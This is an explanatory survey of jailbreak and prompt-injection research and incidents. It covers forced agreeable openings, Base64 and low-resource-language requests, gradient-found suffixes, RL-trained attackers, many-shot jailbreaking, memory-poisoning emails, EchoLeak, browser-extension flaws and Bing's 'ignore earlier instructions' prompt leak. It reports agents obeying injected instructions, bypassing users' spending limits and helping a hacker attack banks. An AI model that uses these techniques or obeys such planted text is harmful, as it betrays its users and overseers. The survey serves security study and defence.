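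The first reason is competing objectives. The assistant's training rewarded it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and keeping endings secret. These goals normally agree, but a customer can make them conflict. Suppose the customer asks for the ending and tells the assistant to begin its answer with a particular cheerful sentence of agreement. Training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and the instruction about the opening looks harmless, so the assistant writes the sentence. In the texts it learned from, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the assistant is now most likely to continue by revealing the ending.

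Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered one when asked directly. It answered seven when told to begin with an agreeable opening, but only two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. When the researchers instead forbade words that refusals usually contain, it answered eight, and when they reversed those rules, it answered none. The sample is small, and demanding an agreeable opening had no effect on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Still, the results with the neutral greeting and the reversed rules suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

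The second reason, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining. The bookshop's assistant was trained on thousands of plain English requests for endings and learned to refuse them. It also learned codes, file formats and minor languages from the internet, but its refusal examples never included these. A customer who asks in one of them may get an answer, because the assistant can follow the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form.

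Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and had the models answer in it too. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered 12. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against this attack, answering only one request, because it mostly failed to understand the encoded text.

This is a reason to doubt that larger models will fix the problem by themselves, since each new ability needs its own coverage in safety training. Size also wouldn't remove the competition between objectives. That trade-off is part of the design in a common form of safety training, where the objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a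 harmful request written in it.

Combining techniques worked much better than using them alone. The best combination used an agreeable opening, forbidden words and encoding, with further demands on style and format. It succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 26 with Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3.

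Training Claude v1.3 against role-play attacks did not protect it from other kinds. The model refused every harmful request framed as role play, and even a harmless one, but for each of the 32 requests at least one other technique worked.

Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect either company's training data, so their evidence for the two mechanisms is indirect, but it has held up fairly well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 rely on ciphers. The researchers chose them for breadth, so the proportion doesn't estimate how common ciphers are, but it would be odd if safety training now covered encoded text well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same mechanism by combining techniques that a model resists individually.

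Models have clearly become better at refusing undisguised harmful requests. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, warn that this improvement is little evidence of how well models resist disguised ones.

### Searching for tokens with the gradient

People found the jailbreaks described so far by thinking about how a model behaves. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could also find jailbreaks. The attack adds a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a person, after the unchanged harmful request.

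The program needs a number to minimise. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because many different answers would satisfy the attacker. Zou and colleagues instead aimed at the first few words of an answer that agrees to the request, on the theory that the model will then carry on. This is the same weakness that the demand for a cheerful opening exploits. If the input is the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ and the desired opening is the $H$ tokens $x^\star_{n+1}$ to $x^\star_{n+H}$, the loss is

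$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n}, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

Each term in the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the next word of the opening, given everything before it. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with that opening.

An attacker can't try every possible suffix, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of 20-token suffixes has 90 digits. Even changing one token at a time leaves 600,000 options at every step. Zou and colleagues used the gradient to narrow these options. The model represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to that row estimates how the loss would change if any other token took its place. The estimate is crude because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and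 replacing a token is a large one. So the program uses the estimates only to pick the most promising candidates at each position. It then runs the model on a random selection of them to get their true losses, keeps the best one and starts again.

To make one suffix work for many requests, the program adds up their losses and includes a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix built on 25 harmful requests to the open-weight model Llama 2 also worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The program can also add up losses over several models, which makes the suffix more likely to transfer to other models.

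Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open-weight models, then tested them on commercial models using 388 new requests. The last column counts a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model attacked | Requests answered without an attack | Requests answered with at least one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
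| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The figure for PaLM-2, a Google model, somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the researchers took eight answers to each input and counted the attack as successful if any one of them succeeded. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because one of the open-weight models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer best between models that have learned in similar ways. The researchers found that the suffix transferred less well when they searched for too long, presumably because it began to exploit quirks of the models they had built it on.

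These results are from 2023 models, and the gradient now looks less important than it did then. In 2025, Rando and colleagues described gradient-based searches as very inefficient and close to random. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports that a random search, which changes tokens and keeps the changes that help, matches or exceeds the gradient methods. The weakness in the models was evidently real, but an attacker can find it without access to their parameters.

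Gradient methods regain much of their effectiveness against models that also accept pictures or sound, because an attacker can change those inputs in very small steps. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that adjust a picture and a text together until the pair gets the model to comply with many different harmful requests.

It is unclear whether developers have ever closed off this kind of attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, asked in June 2026 whether Anthropic had done so, and pointed to the company's safety classifiers as the most likely answer. These are separate models that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. According to Anthropic, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. That figure covers jailbreaks in general,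 so it doesn't show whether the classifiers stop suffix attacks. It also reflects the protection added by the classifiers, and the model itself may be as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Attackers that are themselves language models

Another way to find attacks is to have one language model write them against another. In the simplest version, the attacking model proposes a text, receives the target's answer and tries again. PAIR does this as a conversation, while TAP explores several lines of attack at once and drops those that look unlikely to work. Neither method needs access to the target's parameters, and both produce readable text. But *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search has to start afresh for each new task, which gets expensive.

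Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the attacker. The attacking model writes many attacks, a program rewards those that work, and training makes similar attacks more likely in future. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used an attacker of this kind, which revised its text after seeing the target's output and a score. The obvious difficulty is that an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues express this as a formula. The training method compares $K$ attempts at the same task, and learns only if some of them succeed and some fail. If $s$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the share of groups that teach the attacker something is

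$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - (1-s)^K - s^K\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. For groups of ten and a success rate of 20%, about 89% of groups are useful. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is 1%. Against the best models the success rate at the start is practically zero, and so is the amount learned.

Yin and colleagues trained a small attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models, each of which it could already beat sometimes. They tested it on 560 cases of prompt injection against simulated assistants. An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026, never succeeded. The attacker trained in stages succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Its success rates per attempt were 69.6% and 18.3%. The order of training mattered a great deal, and with a badly chosen model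 at the first stage, the attacker succeeded against Luna within ten tries in only 1.4% of cases.

The attacker also learned techniques that work beyond the models it trained against. Without further training, it succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna. The best previously published methods never succeeded against Luna, so a developer who had tested it with them would have found no vulnerabilities. A low attack success rate can therefore give false reassurance about a model's security.

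OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models, so that each improvement in defence forced the attacker to find something new (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios that weren't used in its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of the attacks in a category it calls direct prompt injections. This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues, who attacked different models in the series on different tasks. But a model can most easily learn to resist the attacker that supplied its training data, so an attacker developed independently would be a fairer test.

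### Which method works best

In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people working by hand still found the strongest attacks on language models, whereas automated methods found the strongest attacks on image models. People can use tricks that are hard to express as a loss function, such as building up a false context over a long conversation. They can also complete attacks that a program has started. When automatically generated suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a member of Zou and colleagues' team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, after which nearly all of the requests succeeded.

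GPT-Red is now much better than human testers at prompt injection. This kind of attack suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attempt worked and can run thousands of attempts in simulation.

The evidence is less clear for jailbreaks of the best-defended systems, where the attacker has to get past both the model and its safety classifiers, and success is harder to score automatically. A large share of the 28 jailbreaks mentioned above came from red-teamers, which suggests that skilled people still matter. But the tests behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined techniques both at random and with expert guidance, and neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

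The methods also overlap. The survey *SoK* (2026) sorts most jailbreaks since 2023 into those that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words, those that use human persuasion strategies, and those that another model writes. The probabilities show the attacker which failed attempts came close. Human strategies exploit the model's general tendency to be helpful. Using another model mainly saves labour, and the other model can start from strategies that people invented.

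### Prompt injection, step by step

In the earlier example of the woman who asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, the assistant might also be able to search her files and send messages.

1. The software around the model assembles one long text. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools, the woman's request and the contents of the emails.
2. One email comes from an attacker. Among ordinary sentences, it has a passage addressed to the assistant, which asks it to find a certain document and send it to an outside address. The attacker may have made this passage invisible on her screen, but the model still receives it.
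3. The model predicts the next token from the whole text. If the passage is convincing enough, the likeliest continuation is no longer a summary but a command to search her files.
4. The software carries out the command, because it carries out any well-formed command from the model. It uses the woman's permissions, so her file store sees nothing unusual. The document joins the text, and the model's next command sends it.
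5. The model then writes the summary she asked for.

An assistant under attack can still give the user a good answer, so Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should examine every step the assistant takes, not only its final reply.

Developers mark the source of each part of the text and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions. But the markings are also tokens, so they make some continuations less likely without stopping the model from acting on the rest of the text.

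Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of attack as indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. People had been writing about prompt injection since 2022, but had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues noticed that once a model retrieves web pages and emails, anyone who can write one of them can give the model instructions. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even if visitors couldn't see it.

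They also listed other methods of attack. An attacker can plant malicious text in a public code library, or get users to copy and paste it. A short passage can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less to detect in the original. An email assistant that can both read and send messages could pass the text on to everyone in the address book, like a computer worm. None of this takes much technical skill. In their tests, the attacker often only had to state a goal, and the model filled in the details.

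### Why the SQL comparison is misleading

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C calls comparisons like Vassilev and colleagues' dangerous. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The database handles the two differently, so it never runs the data, whatever it contains. A language model just predicts the next token of a single text, with no separation between instructions and data to enforce, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

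David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but if the model can't be, its designer has to assume that an attacker will sometimes control it, and ask what the attacker could do with its tools. An assistant that only summarises mail might produce a false summary, but one that can also search files and send messages can leak those files.

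One rule that follows is to limit the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While the woman's assistant reads a stranger's email, it shouldn't be able to do anything that she wouldn't let the stranger do. This rule would have stopped the attack at step 4. It would also stop the assistant from looking up a document that a new client legitimately asked for, which is the kind of work people want assistants to do. The commercial trend is towards more permissions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, and acknowledges that these abilities make the agent a more valuable target.

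Training can still make attacks succeed much less often, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show, but the protection this gives depends on how many times an attacker tries. At a failure rate of 0.05%, an attacker would expect one success in every 2,000 attempts if the attempts were independent, and sending 2,000 emails costs very little. Repeated attempts give no such advantage against a database that keeps commands and data separate.

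### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a model is a much smaller problem than one that gets nearly all of them. A narrow jailbreak works on a single request or a few closely related ones, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests with little or no change. A jailbreak that works on many models is called transferable. Zou and colleagues' suffixes were to some extent both universal and transferable.

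Anthropic uses the distinction in its 2026 draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale has four scores, which are breadth, how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Breadth matters most when causing harm takes several steps, because an attacker with a narrow technique needs a new jailbreak for each step.

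Limiting retries, for instance by closing accounts, helps a defender. Suppose a project needs ten forbidden answers, and a technique works on each with a probability of 75%. If the failures are independent, an attacker with one try at each gets all ten about 6% of the time. With a second try at each, the figure rises to 52%. For a technique that works 5% of the time, the chance is negligible in both cases. These figures are rough because real failures are not independent, since a model tends to refuse the most dangerous steps most firmly.

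The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal is arbitrary. The *AI Security Leaderboard* sets it at a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. If the same threshold were applied to all requests together, the best role-play jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' tests would fall just short on the 32 requests to GPT-4, where it worked on exactly 75%, but pass on the set of 317, where it worked on 86%. It never worked on Claude v1.3. A claim that a model has no known universal jailbreak therefore depends on the threshold, the list of requests and the model version, and the model may still have many narrow jailbreaks. A patient user with a single question needs only one technique that works, and in these tests each of the 32 requests had at least one on both models.

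## Which failures of language models came to light only after release?

The documented failures differ mainly in what went untested before launch. Sometimes nobody had tried a certain kind of input. Sometimes a model had gained an ability that its safeguards were not designed for. Sometimes a company connected a finished model to email, files or a web browser, which gave attackers a new way to reach the model.

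The table gives the dates of six well-known cases. It gives the latest possible month of discovery where the finders did not publish the day.

| Failure | Released | Found or reported | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's model repeats a word, then emits training data | March 2023 | July 11, 2023 | November 2023 |
| GPT-4 answers harmful requests in languages with little training text | March 2023 | By October 2023 | October 2023 |
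| Claude 2 and other models answer harmful requests at the end of very long inputs | July 2023 (Claude 2) | By April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Bing Chat reveals its hidden instructions | February 7, 2023 | February 8, 2023 | February 2023 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot can leak company data after receiving an email (EchoLeak) | November 2023 | January 2025 | June 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome accepts a forged click | August 2025 (preview) | May 21, 2026 | July 2026 |

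The delay between release and discovery ranged from one day to about fourteen months. A long delay doesn't prove that a flaw was hard to find, because the delay also depends on how many people were looking.

### Inputs nobody had tried

Language models memorise some of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set out to measure how much of it an outsider could recover. They call a training passage $x$ extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct an input $p$ that makes the model produce the passage word for word:

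$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

Here $\text{Gen}$ is the model's ordinary process of generating text.

Researchers first tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, by giving it thousands of short random strings and collecting 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to passages of 50 tokens or more that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The figure was about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably similar model without the chat format. These results alone would have suggested that training the model as a chat assistant had solved the problem of it repeating its training data.

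On July 11, 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the training data. This prompt made ChatGPT output training data about 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. With $200 in queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including pieces of novels, computer code and the contact details of real people. They checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them.

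Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of memorised text. The estimate is rough because it assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as a much smaller open model's. But the 10,000 passages are enough to show that chat training left the memorised text in the parameters and only made it less likely to appear.

The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that such requests might break its terms of use. Such a warning can block the known input, but it doesn't remove anything from the parameters. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reported the same drift in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and did not try to extract training data.

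Exploiting the language failure took even less ingenuity. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. They used twelve languages, divided into three groups of four by how much text exists for training models. The group with the least text included Hmong and Guarani. They counted a request as successful for a group if GPT-4 complied in at least one of its four languages.

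| Language of the request | Requests GPT-4 complied with |
|---|---|
| English | 1.0% |
| Any of four languages with much training text | 11.0% |
| Any of four languages with a medium amount | 21.9% |
| Any of four languages with little | 79.0% |

The 79% success rate is for an attacker who tries all four languages, but the best single language still worked on 53% of the requests. That is close to the 56% for the best-known role-play jailbreak of the time, even though the translation attack used no specially invented wording. Google charged only two cents per 1,000 characters for translation.

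The answers were often worse than English ones. In Hmong, two thirds were unclear because GPT-4 misread the request, translated it instead of answering, or produced nonsense. Yong and colleagues also found that the English role-play jailbreak produced more detailed and technical instructions. An attacker who needed precise help would have gained less than the success rate suggests.

This is a clear example of mismatched generalisation. The same tests included Base64 encoding, which had worked on 11 of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests to an earlier version of GPT-4. It worked on 0.2% of Yong and colleagues' requests to the June 2023 version. The two sets of requests differ, but Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against the published attacks. If so, that protection did not cover another weakness of the same kind.

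Yong and colleagues informed OpenAI before they published. They proposed extending red teaming and safety training to many more languages. They pointed out that about 1.2 billion people speak a language with little training text, and that these people were using a model with weaker safeguards whether or not they wanted to attack it.

### Abilities that outgrew the safeguards

At the start of 2023, a typical language model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million. Users wanted this longer context window so they could ask about whole books or large programs, but it also let attackers use much longer prompts.

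*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) described an attack that earlier models had been too limited to allow. The attacker fills the input with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. The attack uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters. For example, a model shown twenty translated sentences is likely to translate the next one better. In this attack, the model learns from the invented exchanges to answer the harmful question.

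With a handful of examples the attack usually failed. As the number of examples $n$ rose into the hundreds, it became much more reliable, along a regular curve:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give the harmful answer, averaged over many questions. $C$ and $K$ are constants, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples help the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. If $K$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling $C$ means the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result. That is a serious obstacle if the input is limited to 4,000 tokens, but a minor one if the limit is a million.

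The larger models tested tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they were better at learning from examples. The attack therefore exploited two improvements that customers were paying for.

Anthropic's researchers led the work on many-shot jailbreaking, and the models they attacked included Claude 2, which the company had released in July 2023. Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing its findings in April 2024. Shortening the context window would have stopped the attack, but users would have lost the ability to submit long inputs. More training against the attack only delayed it. Checking and altering the input before it reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

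### Connections added to a finished model

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web, to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Before each conversation, the software gave the model a page of hidden instructions, which included the internal code name Sydney and a rule not to reveal it. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, asked the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and show what was written at the beginning of the text, and it printed the hidden instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text by posing as a developer, and Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

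Liu's wording stopped working within days, but Liu soon found a replacement. Nobody lost any data. The user was the attacker, so the case is closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection. Still, the case showed that an instruction to keep something secret was no real protection. Later that month, Greshake and colleagues published their attacks through web pages, in which the user was the victim.

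EchoLeak was a much more serious failure of the same design. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails, documents and chats, and Microsoft released it to large customers in November 2023. Aim Labs, the research team of the firm Aim Security, reported the flaw in January 2025. It received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In outline, the attack had four steps:

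1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions were worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let them through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and added the attacker's email to the model's input, along with confidential documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft normally removed links to outside sites, but this one had a form that the filter missed.
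4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The request passed through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, and it carried the confidential text to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, a round-up of prompt injection demonstrations from August 2025, calls the image trick a classic that had appeared in dozens of earlier systems. Willison also warns that an attacker may be able to set up a server within a domain on an approved list. Microsoft had a safeguard at almost every step of the chain, and each had a gap. Testing the safeguards separately would have been less likely than testing the whole chain to reveal that a single attack could get past all of them.

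### Browser agents in 2026

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets a Claude model read pages, click and type in the user's browser. Anthropic released it to invited testers on August 26, 2025, with a prominent warning about prompt injection. Willison (2025) recalls in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that two days before the release he had predicted that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed". The beta opened to all paying subscribers on December 18, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.

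In late April 2026, the security firm LayerX found that Claude's Chrome extension trusted anything from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program had sent it. Any other extension in the browser could therefore send Claude instructions by running a script on that site. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* reports that an attacker could use this to steal private files and send emails without the user noticing. In May, Anthropic restricted outside programs to nine fixed tasks. Three of these tell Claude to read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

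On May 21, another firm, Manifold Security, reported a flaw in the repaired version. The extension started a task when the user clicked a particular button, but it did not check that the click came from a person, so another extension could forge it. By default, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned approval off, the task ran silently, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. TechRadar (2026) names Ax Sharma as the researcher who found it.

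Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report from LayerX. On July 7, after eight more releases, Manifold found the same code in the current version. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked that version, confirmed the finding and reported that Anthropic had not issued a patch as of July 14. Manifold said adding one line of code would be enough to reject forged clicks.

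The forged click gave an attacker less power than LayerX's original attack, because the attacker could start one of the nine tasks but not write new instructions. It worked the same whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the fault was in the extension. Testing the model alone could not have found the fault, but Anthropic had built both the model and the extension, so it could have tested them together.

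In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the firm Forever Security demonstrated an attack on AI features in five browser products, including Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The attacker first had to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the demonstrations could reach files, sensors and browser data. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft issued patches and that the research earned more than $20,000 in rewards from the companies.

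In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described another flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude on a desktop computer. A malicious extension could use it to run code on that computer, even from a different machine signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman objects that removing Dispatch leaves the basic problem in place, because other Claude features also let the web control an agent on the user's machine.

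### An email that changes an agent's memory

An ordinary prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends. But many personal agents keep notes about their users between conversations, so an attacker who adds a false note may influence the agent for weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a single email could add such a note in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026).

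An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, said nothing about it to the user, and acted on it in a later conversation. The attacker could send only one email and never saw how the agent reacted. To prepare, the researchers built an imitation of a personal agent and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write emails that worked on it. They then sent one email for each of 56 new test cases to other agents, mixed in with harmless mail.

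The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against the personal agent OpenClaw running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's tools and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on agents that stored their memories differently, and the defences the team tried did not stop it.

These results depend on the assumption that users rarely check an agent's stored notes or the record of its actions. That seems realistic for most people, although a cautious user could find the false entry in the notes and delete it. The inboxes belonged to the researchers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another study from July, also used invented tasks and data. One of its test emails contained an instruction to copy an outside address on all future messages to clients. The study also tested a defence that made the attack substantially less effective.

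The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) groups the Claude for Chrome flaw and a memory attack with two other findings from July. In one, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep altered an open-weight model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole, which took about an hour, less than £75 and ten training examples. They poisoned the model rather than exploiting a flaw in the original, but someone who downloaded the altered copy would have had little chance of noticing.

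The security firm PromptArmor spent six weeks tracking 2,517 connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed. Suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which models read when they decide what to do. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. Even if a company had tested its assistant thoroughly at the start of the six weeks, its tests would not have covered these changes.

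The Next Web concludes that the model behaved properly in all four cases and that the software around it failed. This is convincing for the forged click and the changing connectors. It's less convincing for the memory attack, in which the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. The surrounding software made the consequences worse, but a model that reliably ignored such instructions would have prevented them.

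### Demonstrations and real harm

Researchers carried out almost all of these attacks on their own accounts or test systems, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it. The same applies to a November 2026 test in which researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tried to trick shopping and payment agents into overspending. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of the ten leading models they tested bypassed their users' rules and raised the spending limit.

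Criminals caused harm with AI agents in 2026, but the largest reported cases were not prompt injections. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign, uncovered by the security firm Gambit, in which thieves used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to attack companies' systems for about $25 per scan. The agents did what their users asked, and the victims were other people.

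A second campaign did involve a jailbreak. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report that the security firm SOCRadar published on November 20. A French-speaking attacker with little technical skill typed 1,801 orders in everyday language over nine days. The jailbroken agent wrote the necessary programs and attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. Investigators later found 10 gigabytes of stolen data on the attacker's server. If SOCRadar's reconstruction is right, a model's safeguards failed and this contributed directly to a serious crime.

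There is good evidence that people have attempted prompt injection. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages per month for planted instructions, and the security firm Forcepoint ran its own study. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that both found real examples. Google's search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, so it probably missed some. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, also describes planted instructions on live websites.

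The examples vary in how dangerous they are. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* lists some of Forcepoint's. One site told AI agents to send their users to particular web addresses, apparently to attract visitors. Another directed them to a private administration page. A third displayed a code that imitated a command from Anthropic to refuse, which looks more like an attempt to keep AI systems away than to steal anything. Hackread presents these as attacks in progress, but the instructions show only that somebody wanted agents to obey them. Finding out whether any did would require records from the agents themselves.

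In July 2026, the security firm Proofpoint said that criminals on closed forums were also developing and selling tools for prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month. Proofpoint took this as a sign that attackers were preparing, which is a weaker claim than saying they had succeeded. Like other security firms, it sells protection against the threats it describes. None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data to a planted instruction.

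### Alibaba Cloud's injected prompts

A large company planted the instructions in the best-documented real use of prompt injection from late 2026. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool for managing Alibaba Cloud services. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to fail, and the agent received a page of English text addressed to it instead of an ordinary error message.

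The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text: the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, tools and instructions. None of this was related to the developer's requests.

The developer considered whether someone had tampered with the connection. A separate program received the same text over a connection with a valid Alibaba Cloud certificate, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. This suggested that the text came from Alibaba's own service, although another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. On December 2, the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It called the text a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop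 using prompts as countermeasures.

That explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the account. The developer did not provide any of the information, and there is no sign that another user's agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

The attempt in this incident is confirmed, but no harm has been confirmed. The incident also weakens the case for the common security advice to let agents read only trusted sources, because the instructions came over a properly secured connection from the company whose service the agent was supposed to be using.

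### Only published flaws can be counted

A list like this contains only the flaws that someone found, recognised and chose to publish. Each of these steps removes some cases.

A failure can be hard to recognise even when people see it. In early August 2023, several people independently noticed that ChatGPT produced strange text when it repeated a word, and at least one of them posted about it. They didn't realise that the text was training data. Nasr and colleagues say they also missed this at first. To confirm it, they had to compare the output with nine terabytes of web text, which took three weeks on a very large computer. With only 200 gigabytes, they would have detected less than a fifth of the copied passages.

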